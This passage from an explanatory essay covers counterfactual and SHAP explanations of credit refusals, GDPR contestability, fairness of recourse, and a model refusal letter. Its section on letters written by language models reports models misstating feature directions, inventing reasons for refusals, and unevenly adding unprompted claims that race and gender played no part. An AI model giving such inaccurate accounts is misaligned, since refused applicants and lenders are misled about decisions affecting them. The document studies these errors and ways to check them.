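Turbal and colleagues slightly altered the weights of a neural network in a test on the HELOC data. All of their counterfactuals still led to approval under every altered version, while none from a competing method, T:Rex, did. But their counterfactuals required changes nearly twice as large. On German Credit, the two methods hardly differed. Turbal and colleagues' method works for linear models and neural networks, but not for the tree-based models that many lenders use.

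Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object that advice designed to remain valid when a model changes puts the burden of those changes on applicants, while the lender stays free to make them. They split each of 39 datasets into two periods, gave advice based on a model from the first, and checked it against models from the second. Advice that remained valid more often also tended to widen the gap between demographic groups in how much refused people had to change. It pushed people towards profiles common among successful applicants, which are mostly those of the majority.

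One proposal is for the lender to train several equally good replacement models and choose the one that would approve the most people who followed its past advice. If a randomly chosen replacement would approve a person with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent candidates would do so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or 87.5 percent when *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 3. The real gain is smaller, because the lender has to use one model for everybody and the best model for one applicant may reject another. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 candidates helped most where about half of the advice would otherwise have failed. This divides the work more fairly, since developers often train many candidates anyway, but it doesn't help an applicant who goes to a different lender.

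Applicants can also undermine the advice by following it. If many people improve a feature that is correlated with repayment but doesn't cause it, the feature stops predicting repayment, and the next model may refuse them. According to *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), without further assumptions, only advice that aims to improve the underlying outcome, here the ability to repay, is certain to avoid this problem. Competition has a similar effect when a lender funds only its 100 best applicants each month, because the score needed for a loan rises if everyone improves. Ceccon and Radanović (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, design recommendations to stay valid for a fixed period while the pool of applicants adapts.

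Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could also commit to assessing the person's next application with the old model, or agree by contract to approve her if she meets the terms of the counterfactual within a set period.

### Unequal burdens

Two groups can have the same approval rate even though refused members of one group need much larger changes to be approved. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) call this masked inequality in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, because tests that compare approvals or error rates do not detect it. In their mortgage data, refused women needed larger changes than refused men even when the model met the standard fairness criteria.

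Penalising the gap during training reduced it. When features were treated as independent, the gap shrank by more than half and predictions changed only modestly. When causal links between features were included, it shrank by over 90 percent, but predictions changed more and the lender's expected losses rose.

The method used to search for counterfactuals can also create inequality. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) compared three types of model and three search methods on five datasets. The type of model made no statistically significant difference to the gap between groups, but the search method did. Copying the nearest approved record was the least fair method, and an evolutionary search that did not depend on nearby records was the fairest. A group with few approved members in the data has fewer close neighbours to copy. SHAP-based methods that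 borrow values from approved neighbours may well share this weakness, although Cavus and Yardimci did not test them. Some of their samples were small, with only 14 refused people from the disadvantaged group in German Credit.

Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, want similar individuals to receive similar advice, and groups to have equally effective advice and the same number of options. They take it as a sign of bias if a lender tells one applicant to earn more and a financially similar applicant of another gender to find a co-signer. A single pair like this doesn't establish bias, because nearly identical people can have different closest routes to approval. A consistent pattern across many pairs would be much better evidence. The lender can check for such a pattern by comparing the average effort its counterfactuals require from each group, using the same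 measure of effort and the same limits for everyone.

### Whether the GDPR requires usable advice

The GDPR requires the controller to explain a decision it has already made. Whether the GDPR also requires advice the person can use is disputed. The judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria ties the explanation to contesting the decision and leaves counterfactuals optional. Wachter and colleagues concede that the GDPR does not directly address using explanations to get a better result next time.

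Two sources give some support to a broader duty. Wachter and colleagues cite the Article 29 Working Party, which thought an insurer could usefully give customers "tips on how to improve these habits" and so lower their premiums. The Bayreuth court expected its order to help the woman avoid behaviour that lowers her score. But neither said that an explanation is valid only if the person can act on it. For now, the more convincing view is that a true and intelligible explanation can satisfy the GDPR even if it doesn't show the person how to change the outcome.

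### Wording that does not read as a promise

A lender should keep its account of the past decision separate from any advice about the next one. For the loan applicant, the account could read:

> On 3 March we refused your application because it scored 26 points and we required 40. If your income had been €34,430 a year on that date, with the same debt payments of €12,000 a year and the same account, we would have approved the loan on the terms you requested. We may assess a new application differently.

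The date and the past tense show that the statement is about one decision, whereas "If you earn €34,430, we will approve you" would be a promise. The applicant can also see what the lender held constant. The letter includes the loan terms because approval at a high interest rate may be worthless to her. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender free to choose the target could pick the interest rate that earns it the most.

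If the lender wants to help her reapply, it can add a separate paragraph with two or three realistic options. It should warn her that moving her account to another bank would lower her score, and give the date, if any, until which it will apply the March criteria.

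## Whether the explanation helps a person contest the decision

Someone who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and tries to get a better decision next time, while someone who contests it argues that the lender should have decided differently on the facts as they stood. If the applicant repays an existing loan in April, she improves her next application, but the refusal of 3 March was still correct. If she had already repaid that loan in February and the lender still counted it, the refusal was wrong.

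Huang and Grote (2026) add in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that advice on recourse assumes the lender and the applicant can cooperate. In a dispute, the lender may lose money or reputation if the applicant finds a mistake, so it has a reason to choose explanations that reveal none. The relevant features also differ, because advice has to concern things the applicant can change, while a complaint may concern her age or sex.

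### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define two standards, both based on the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the facts, so that the lender approves an applicant who would repay and refuses one who would not. Since nobody knows this in advance, lenders rely on probabilities. A decision is epistemically correct if the lender approves the applicant exactly when her true probability of repayment, given her true features, is above its threshold. In symbols:

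$$d^* = y, \qquad d(x) = 1 \text{ if } p(x) > \tau, \qquad \hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = 1 \text{ if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

Here *y* is 1 if she would repay and 0 if not, *p(x)* is the true probability of repayment for people with her features *x*, and τ is the threshold. The last expression is the lender's actual decision, which uses the model's estimate *p̂* and the recorded features *x̃*. That decision can be wrong because the estimate or the record is inaccurate.

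A decision can be epistemically correct and still turn out to be normatively wrong, as when a lender approves a careful borrower who then loses her job.

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately do not challenge the lender's principles. An applicant who thinks that the lender is too cautious, or that its criteria discriminate, needs other arguments. The advantage of their approach is that a lender cannot easily reject its own principles in a negotiation, which matters because most disputes never reach a court.

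### When an explanation looks wrong

People usually judge an explanation by comparing it with a rule of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues used examples from the German Credit data to examine what three such comparisons would each prove if the rule of thumb were right.

The first rule is that nearly identical people should get the same decision. One refused applicant had asked for a loan of 1,344, and the model would have approved a request for 1,382. If the rule applies here, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it may be the approval of the larger request. Suppose an applicant's true probability of repayment is 20 percent, the model doubles it to 40, and the lender requires more than 50. A similar applicant with a true probability of 26 percent gets an estimate of 52 and a loan. The two decisions are inconsistent, but the approval is the mistake because both applicants' true probabilities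 are below the lender's threshold.

The example with the two loan amounts is extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, and their decision tree was right in only 68 percent of cases, while approving everyone would have been right in 70 percent.

The second rule is that some features should only help or only hurt. LIME gave the same applicant's loan amount a positive weight, although asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances. If that expectation is right and LIME fits the model closely enough, some probability estimate near the applicant must be wrong. But a wrong estimate does not always lead to a wrong decision, since someone with a true probability of 60 percent and an estimate of 80 percent gets the loan either way.

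The third rule is that certain facts are enough to justify a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues compared such rules with Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. If an anchor leads to refusal where a correct rule requires approval, the model is wrong about some of the people who meet the conditions of both. They concluded that this is not enough to make a case for reversal. The exception is an applicant who herself meets a rule that correctly requires approval, because her refusal was wrong. But she can show that from the rule and the refusal alone, without the anchor.

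Apart from that exception, all three comparisons show only that the model makes errors on some inputs close to the applicant's. Most models do, so the lender can admit this and still defend its decision about her.

### Whether the argument covers SHAP values

Freiesleben and colleagues reject Counterfactual SHAP in a footnote, because it relies heavily on the model's predictions for records far from the person's own and so cannot reliably reveal even a nearby error. They do not analyse ordinary SHAP values, but the objection applies at least as strongly to those, since their reference group is usually further away. In an earlier example, two lenders both gave account age a SHAP value of −12, even though one would have lowered the applicant's score if the account had been a year older. The SHAP value could not reveal this oddity, although LIME could have.

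A SHAP value that contradicts a rule of thumb can prove that the model is wrong in some cases. Suppose an applicant earns more than everyone in the reference group, yet her income has a negative SHAP value. The value is an average of the changes in the score when her income replaces theirs, so the higher income lowered the score in at least one comparison. If higher incomes never make repayment less likely, the model is wrong in that comparison. But the comparison may combine her income with someone else's debts and account age, so the error may concern a person quite unlike her.

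SHAP values are also a poor guide to errors in the data. In a linear model with weight *w*, a feature's SHAP value and the effect of correcting it are

$$\phi = w(\tilde{x} - \bar{x}), \qquad \Delta = w(x - \tilde{x})$$

where *x̄* is the reference group's average. The SHAP value depends on how far the recorded value is from the average, while the effect of a correction depends on how far it is from the truth. If the lender records an account as six years old, the average, account age gets a SHAP value of 0. If the account is really ten years old, correcting the record adds 12 points.

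Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation challenges only an approximation of the model. This is true of LIME but less so of exact SHAP values, which come from the model's own scores. Still, successfully disputing SHAP values may not change the decision. If the applicant persuades the lender to compare her with similar approved people, the SHAP value of her income changes from −20 to −2, but her score is still 26.

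### What explanations can contribute

Huang and Grote give the best reply to this criticism, although they are pessimistic about counterfactuals. They distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision, and count a decision as contestable if the person can meet the lower standard. Freiesleben and colleagues' results concern the higher standard. If a refusal turns into an approval when the applicant asks for a slightly larger loan, a loan officer has a good reason to look at the file, even though the change does not prove that the refusal was wrong.

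An explanation can also help people work out which evidence to bring. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that the model would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan, presumably because vegans often lack iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and has to avoid getting too much iron. Without the counterfactual, he might not have thought to mention his thalassemia. He also needs some medical knowledge to see the connection, so Huang and Grote suggest that case workers help people prepare their objections.

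Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, write that people use intuition to judge an explanation. They cite a model that had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors could see that this was wrong and dangerous. Patients with asthma had done better in the data because they went to hospital earlier and were treated faster. Such an error affects every patient with asthma, so each has good grounds to ask for a new assessment, even if some would get the same result.

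Intuition is much less helpful when a pattern is merely strange. If the model had linked pneumonia risk to skin cancer, even an expert might not have known whether to believe it. People are also good at inventing reasons for a pattern. Selbst and Barocas recall an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing their paper, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and concluded that the opposite explanation would have been just as convincing. They recommend that organisations also document how they built a model, including its purpose. An applicant could then find out, for instance, that the lender had designed the model to maximise profit rather than to predict repayment.

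The 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues contains only one example of a successful challenge, which concerns inaccurate or missing data.

### An error in the file

Suppose the lender tells the loan applicant, "Had your debt share been 26 percent, we would have approved the loan." She is surprised, because she pays €7,500 a year on her debts out of an income of €30,000, which is 25 percent. She asks for her data and finds that the lender recorded payments of €12,000. The extra €4,500 belongs to a loan she had repaid before she applied. With the correct figure she scores 60 − 25 + 6 = 41, and the lender should have approved her.

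She needs both the disclosed data, which show that the lender made an error, and the counterfactual, which shows that the error changed the decision. If her true payments had been €9,000, the record would still have been wrong, but she would have scored 36 and been refused anyway.

Freiesleben and colleagues treat an error in the applicant's record as one of three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. If the model is accurate for people with her true features and approves her once the lender corrects the record, the refusal was epistemically wrong. The lender could dispute this only by questioning its own model.

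The counterfactual helped because it happened to concern the feature with the error, unlike the one about an income of €37,000. Huang and Grote make the same point with the example of a mortgage applicant called Aisha, whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. Because such errors are more or less random, no rule for choosing counterfactuals will reliably expose them. Huang and Grote recommend asking people to check their records and rerunning the application after any correction.

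SHAP values can suggest which entries to check first, but they do not replace the full list. If the lender compares the applicant with the average applicant, income ranks first, so she may start with her payslips.

### Evidence outside the file

The second kind of evidence is information that the model did not use. Freiesleben and colleagues call it overruling evidence and give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. The lender has no model that includes such a contract, so the applicant has to explain why it makes repayment more likely, and a person has to assess her argument.

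They support this with a proof that using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the probability estimates are perfect. As stated, this holds only if the lender's threshold for approval is a 50 percent chance of repayment. Suppose the lender requires a 90 percent chance, and 100 applicants each have a 91 percent chance. It approves them all, and about 9 default. New information then shows that half of them have an 89 percent chance and the other half have a 93 percent chance. The lender now refuses the first 50, of whom about 44 would have repaid, and 3 or 4 of the others default. Wrong decisions rise from about 9 to about 48.

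This problem changes the argument for considering new evidence but does not defeat it. If the threshold reflects how much worse a default is than a lost customer, more information cannot increase the expected cost of the lender's mistakes, so the lender has its own reason to read the contract.

### When equally good models disagree

The third kind of evidence comes from other models that the lender could equally well have used. Developers make many choices without a strong reason, such as the random seed for training. Suppose the lender trains ten models that differ only in such choices and are about equally accurate, and three of them would approve the applicant. Seven of the ten are wrong about her if approval is right, and three are wrong if refusal is right, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that,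 in general, this chance is at least the share of models that approve or the share that refuse, whichever is smaller.

When models disagree about whether to refuse a loan applicant, the disagreement is better evidence for a review of her refusal than for a reversal. She can use it to show that luck played a part, which is a good reason for a person to examine her case. But it doesn't measure the chance that the refusal was wrong. The refusal may have been the right decision, and the lender can reply that most of the models agreed with it.

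### Protected features and proxies

A single counterfactual can prove the most in cases of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him that it did not have to justify its decision. He had no record of missed payments, and the company had not looked at his income. His score depended on factors such as his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

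Finland's non-discrimination tribunal ruled in April 2018 that this was discrimination on several grounds at once, which Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* calls "direct multiple discrimination". The tribunal banned the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000. The two counterfactuals were powerful evidence, but a search limited to things the man could change would have missed both. They emerged only after an ombudsman had investigated for more than a year.

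In the loan model, a counterfactual can hide such a feature completely. Suppose the model also deducts 15 points from residents of one district, most of whom belong to an ethnic minority. A second applicant lives there, earns €30,000, has a debt share of 25 percent and opened his account two years ago. He scores 26, but would score 41 if he lived anywhere else. With an income of €37,000 he would reach 40, so the lender can truthfully send him the same sentence as the first applicant: "Had your income been €37,000, we would have approved the loan."

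A full list of SHAP values would reveal the deduction if the reference group included people from other districts. If a fifth of the group lives in his district, the group loses 3 points on average and he loses 15, so the district gets a SHAP value of −12. But if the lender compares him only with people from the same district, the value is 0.

He may also ask about the wrong feature. The model has no input for ethnicity, so changing his ethnicity would not change his score, and the lender could present this as proof that it treats everyone equally. He would have to ask about the district and know who lives there. Testing combinations of features is harder still. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a non-white woman who would have been accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own ethnicity. With five protected features, there are 31 combinations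 of changes to test, even if each feature has only one alternative value.

A model can treat similar people differently and still give them the same outcome. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, paired people in the German Credit data with financially similar people of the other sex and compared their explanations. They used integrated gradients, which, like SHAP, divides a score among features. Across six models, 68 to 92 percent of people had a counterpart with the same prediction but a noticeably different explanation. Not all of these differences are bias, because the matching used only seven of the 20 features and the pairs could differ in the rest. A lender or regulator can make such comparisons, but an applicant cannot because she sees only her own explanation.

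In April 2026 the Finnish financial supervisor (FIN-FSA, 2026) reported that some credit institutions had not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law.

### What to supply, and which rights cover it

The Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the explanation must enable a person to contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals and similar explanations alone do not satisfy the GDPR. That conclusion is too strong for Article 15(1)(h), because the Court accepted that a counterfactual could be transparent enough. It is more convincing for the separate right to contest the decision in Article 22(3), because a lender that sends a good explanation but has nobody to consider objections has not met its duty under that article.

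The table lists what an applicant needs besides the explanation.

| What she needs | What it can show | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| All the data the lender used about her, with their source | The record was wrong | Article 15 GDPR |
| Correction of the record | (follows from proof of the error) | Article 16 GDPR |
| The decision on the corrected data | The error mattered | Article 22(3), by implication |
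| A person who will consider new evidence and can change the outcome | The model missed something relevant | Article 22(3) |
| Answers to several questions of the form "what if?" | An error or an unlawful feature mattered | Disputable |
| The decisions of equally good models | The refusal depended partly on luck | No clear right |
| Tests of protected features and proxies | Discrimination | Mainly equality law |

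For the disputable items, Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to an explanation covers any evidence that helps a person understand the decision. They also cite recital 71, under which controllers should correct inaccuracies and minimise errors. This supports answering a few questions about altered data, which takes the lender little effort, though unlimited questions would let applicants reconstruct the model. The recital does not mention training extra models, so it is a weak basis for requiring a lender to do so.

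Article 16 lets the applicant have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, but it does not require the lender to decide again. She should therefore ask for the correction and contest the decision in the same letter. If the error came from a credit agency, she should also write to the agency. Article 19 normally requires the agency to pass the correction on to everyone who received the wrong data from it.

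A reviewer who only reruns the model on the same file will get 26 points again, whether the applicant asks for the review under Article 22(3) or the Consumer Credit Directive. The reviewer needs the corrected data and any new evidence.

Finland's data protection ombudsman treated Svea Ekonomi's online credit decisions as automated decisions under Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports that the ombudsman ordered the company to explain to the complainant the logic, its role in the decision and its consequences. But the GDPR's special protection for sensitive data does not cover sex, age or mother tongue as such. Someone refused credit for those reasons can use the GDPR to obtain evidence, but will usually need equality law to show that the refusal was unlawful.

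## Writing the explanation, and what readers make of it

Once a lender has tested its reasons and counterfactuals, it still has to put them into words that the applicant can use. It could simply send her the output of its SHAP software:

> Our automated system has assessed your application, and the result is negative.
>
> | Feature | Weight | SHAP value | |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | income_k | 2.0 | −20.0 | ██████████ |
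> | account_age | 3.0 | −12.0 | ██████ |
> | debt_share | −1.0 | −10.0 | █████ |
>
> The base value is 68.0, and the model output is 26.0.

Every number here is correct, but the applicant cannot tell that she needed 40 points or that the 68 belongs to an average applicant. She may read −20 as €20,000. Account age has the largest weight and income the largest SHAP value, so she doesn't know which of them was the main reason. She also cannot see what income the lender recorded or whom to ask. A better letter would be:

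> On 3 March we refused your loan application. Our software made this decision automatically. It calculates a score from your income, your debt payments and the age of your account, and refuses every application below 40 points. Yours scored 26.
>
> We used these data:
>
> - Income: €30,000 a year (from your application)
> - Debt payments: €12,000 a year, which is 40 percent of your income (€7,500 for a car loan and €4,500 for a personal loan, both reported by a credit agency)
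> - Account: opened two years ago (from our records)
>
> We compared you with people in a similar financial position whose applications we approved. Your debt payments counted most against you, because these people spend 29 percent of their income on debt on average. Your account also counted against you, because theirs are five years old on average. Compared with all our applicants, who earn €40,000 on average, your income counted most against you. We consider these three things because customers with lower incomes, heavier debts or newer accounts have missed payments more often.
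>
> We would have approved the loan on the terms you requested if, on 3 March, either:
>
> - your debt payments had been €7,800 a year, with the same income, or
> - your income had been €34,430 a year, with the same debt payments.
>
> These figures explain a past decision, and we may assess a new application differently. Moving your account to another bank would lower your score. This refusal will not count against you if you apply again.
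>
> If any of the data are wrong, or if we should know something else, such as a new job, you can reply to this letter. A loan officer who can change the decision will look at your application again. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

### Why the letter contains these things

The first paragraph gives the procedure and the threshold, which neither SHAP values nor counterfactuals contain. The data list shows each loan separately because a total of €12,000 may look plausible to someone who does not know her exact payments. If she repaid the personal loan in February, she will notice the €4,500 immediately. She can see from the source that the credit agency needs to correct its records too.

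Two reasons are enough for the main comparison because debt and account age account for 20 of the 22 points separating her from the similar approved applicants. The letter also mentions income because the leading reason depends on the comparison. For a larger model, three or four reasons are a sensible limit. American regulators recommend up to four, and researchers who generate such texts automatically tend to choose three or four. The letter ranks the reasons in words and leaves out the SHAP values, which would mean little to her and, combined with the averages, would reveal the model's weights.

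The letter gives two counterfactuals so that she has a choice. It leaves out the third, an older account, because she could only wait for that. Account age still remains one of the reasons. The lender should not assume she prefers the mathematically smallest change. A pilot study in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the usual measures of a good counterfactual often did not match people's preferences.

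The remaining paragraphs keep the explanation from reading as a promise and tell her how to object.

### What legal experts thought of SHAP, DiCE and rules

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR specialists to judge explanations of a fictional bank's refusals. They contacted about thirty experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six interviews of about half an hour each. The experts answered the questionnaire as if they were the bank's internal legal adviser, judging explanations written for an ordinary customer.

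The bank's model was a random forest trained on German credit data. Every expert saw a SHAP chart for the model as a whole and two of three explanations of an individual refusal: SHAP charts for that customer, a table with two DiCE counterfactuals, and a pair of rules from the LORE method. One rule gives conditions that led to the refusal, and the other conditions that would have led to approval. Each expert judged the explanations for two customers the model had rated as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly.

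| Explanation | Experts | Main reactions |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | Unclear, and no help in contesting a decision |
| SHAP, one customer | 8 | Somewhat useful; split on whether it helps to contest; poor for checking lawfulness |
| DiCE | 6 | Helped understanding but left questions; a small majority thought it helps to contest; poor for checking lawfulness |
| LORE | 4 | Anything from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible"; too little on the reasons |

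The experts generally found the explanations hard to follow, and several doubted that an average customer would understand them. One thought the DiCE table "great to make a customer happy" but could not see how it would help anyone detect discrimination. Whether the refusal was correct made little difference to their answers. State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

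In the interviews, the experts mostly wanted plain text with a picture. One suggested layers, with a short explanation first and more detail for readers who click on it. A lender could put the letter in the first layer and the full list of SHAP values, with a description of both reference groups, in the second. Two experts also wanted a justification of why the decision was lawful and reasonable, in addition to an explanation of how the model reached it.

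With so few participants, a small majority may mean a margin of only one or two people. The experts were also guessing what customers would understand, and only a study of customers can establish that.

### What lay readers like and what they understand

Studies of lay readers often measure which explanation people prefer. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) reports such a study of "even if" explanations, such as "Even if your account had been two years older, we would have refused the loan." Each participant saw 32 loan decisions, each with a bare version of the explanation and a fuller one that added a second feature to support it. Participants found the fuller version more useful in 80 percent of choices about refusals and 69 percent of those about approvals.

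In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated counterfactuals on seven qualities. How feasible the suggested change seemed and how much people trusted the explanation best predicted their overall satisfaction. Completeness mattered in some analyses, and fairness did not emerge as a factor.

These results support a letter that gives some detail and suggests changes people could make. They do not show that anyone understood the decision, because a person can be satisfied with a false explanation if the suggested change sounds easy.

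In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) measured performance as well as opinions. They had 288 people approve or reject eight loan applications with varying help from a model: none, its prediction alone, or its prediction with an explanation. The explanations were similar cases, feature weights, rules or counterfactuals. Feature weights did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of help. People found counterfactuals harder to understand, but they raised people's overall accuracy. When the model was right, counterfactuals also made people follow it more often and with less mental effort.

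This is a reason not to choose an explanation by asking people how clear it is. But the gain in accuracy doesn't prove that people understood either, because someone who simply agrees more often with a model that is usually right will also make fewer mistakes. The participants were also acting as loan officers, whereas a refused applicant has to decide whether the model was wrong about her.

The crowd workers who did no better than guessing with SHAP values took a more direct test of understanding, because they had to predict how a change would affect the model's output. However, in an experiment by Wang and Yin (2022), which Cau and Spano describe, participants predicted whether offenders would reoffend. For those who knew something about the subject, feature weights met more of the researchers' criteria (understanding, awareness of uncertainty and well-judged trust) than other explanations,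 including counterfactuals.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) recommends counterfactuals for the people affected by a decision, and SHAP and similar methods for developers and auditors. This is a reasonable starting point, but the paper bases it on each group's goals and knowledge and did not test it on readers. The evidence is too weak to justify leaving the reasons out of the applicant's letter, especially since the applicant has a right to them.

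A lender can test its letter cheaply by giving it to people outside the company and asking them questions with known answers. One question could be, "Would the lender have approved the loan if the applicant had already repaid her personal loan?" The answer is yes, because her payments would have been €7,500, which is below €7,800. Another could be, "Does the letter promise her a loan if she earns €34,430 next year?" If many readers get these questions wrong, the lender should rewrite the letter, even if those readers like it.

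### Letters written by language models

Many researchers now have language models turn SHAP values into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five models on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Their prompt had five parts:

1. a description of the data and of what the model predicts
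2. an explanation of SHAP values
3. the person's data, with the averages for accepted people, the predicted probability and the threshold
4. the three features with the largest SHAP values, positive or negative
5. instructions on what to write and in what style.

One resulting letter described the applicant's repayment period of 48 months as much longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. A lender that uses this kind of prompt should compute the SHAP values against the same approved applicants. Otherwise the letter will rank the reasons by comparison with one group and illustrate them with averages from another.

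The table shows how often each model made mistakes in the letters about German Credit applicants.

| Language model | Wrong value | Wrong direction | Wrong rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Large | 10.0% | 19.0% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 39.5% | 26.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 8.3% | 32.2% | 29.7% |

More capable models than these were available by the end of 2026 and probably make fewer mistakes. But a lender may prefer a small model it can run itself, because sending applicants' financial data to an outside company raises further data protection problems. The small models in this test were the least accurate.

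Most of the errors about a feature's direction were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods. In 86 percent of them, the letter presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. The German Credit model, for instance, counted having no checking account in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. When none of the three features supported the decision, some models invented a reason, telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past difficulties.

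These errors affected some groups more than others. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini's explanations gave the opposite effect in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the explanations got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men. Hiding each person's sex would not solve this, because the work experience triggered the error.

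In letters to 38 percent of non-white law school applicants, but only 12 percent of white ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that race and gender had played no part in the decision. Because the letters were limited to 250 words, those with this disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other features.

### Checking every sentence

*How good is my story?* (2024), by Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, introduced an automatic check for these errors. A second language model reads the text without seeing the SHAP values and lists each feature's value, direction and rank as the text presents them. An ordinary program then compares the list with the SHAP table. The researchers tried the check on 60 texts they had written themselves. It flagged eight, and seven of these did contain mistakes, so lenders should also check letters written by employees.

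*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses the errors to improve the text. The program reports them to the language model that wrote the text, the model revises it, and the check runs again. About 30 of the first 100 texts, each at most ten sentences about four features, contained an error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the simplest version of the system, three still did after the revisions. Adding another model to improve the flow of the text made the order of the reasons less accurate on four of the five datasets.

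This check covers only statements about features. A letter contains other claims, and the lender has to compare each with the right source:

| Sentence in the letter | What to check it against |
|---|---|
| "Your debt payments were €12,000 a year" | The record used for the decision |
| "Your debt payments counted most against you" | The sign and rank of the SHAP values for the comparison named |
| "These people spend 29 percent on average" | The average of that reference group |
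| "With payments of €7,800, we would have approved the loan" | A new run of the whole system |
| "Customers with newer accounts have missed payments more often" | The lender's repayment statistics |
| Any other statement about the applicant or the reasons | If no record supports it, delete it |

For a model with three features, a template with blanks for the figures is safer than a language model, which might describe a helpful feature as harmful because that sounds more natural. A program that fills in the template cannot make this error, because it chooses the sentence for each feature by the sign of its SHAP value.

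### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Legal scholars and computer scientists have also tried to match explanation methods directly to legal duties. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared the requirements of data protection law, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability. They concluded that each field needs explanations with different properties and that existing methods do not fully meet these needs. The main gaps concern whether explanations are correct and how confident one can be in them.

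Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, turned such a comparison into numbers. They graded ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and decided which properties each article of the AI Act requires. For Article 86, the right to an explanation, they require a method to name all the features that influenced the outcome and no others, to be stable, and to be brief. Resistance to manipulation counts half. SHAP's grades, divided by 5, give

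$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1 + 1}{2} + \frac{0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{1.5} + 0.6\right) = 0.8$$

The three terms stand for faithfulness, robustness and brevity. SHAP ranks first. DiCE scores 0.67 on the same calculation, mainly because its counterfactuals can change from one run to the next.

The ranking depends on disputable grades. ChatGPT proposed them, and Sovrano and colleagues then revised every grade using published research. SHAP gets full marks for naming the right features, which is too generous if the outcome to be explained is the decision rather than the score. In the earlier fraud check, the warning sign with the largest SHAP value never affected the decision. If SHAP got a 3 instead of a 5 for both properties, it would score 0.67, the same as DiCE.

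The scores also don't measure how the organisation presents the explanation. The bare chart and the full letter at the start of this section use the same method, so both would score 0.8. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance.

### Explanation or justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that technical explanations alone are not enough for consumers. He writes that methods such as SHAP mainly help developers understand and improve their models, and that the raw results mean little to a refused borrower. A lender that sends only these results formally complies with the law but helps no one, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". He cites studies, including his own, in which lawyers struggled to make sense of such results.

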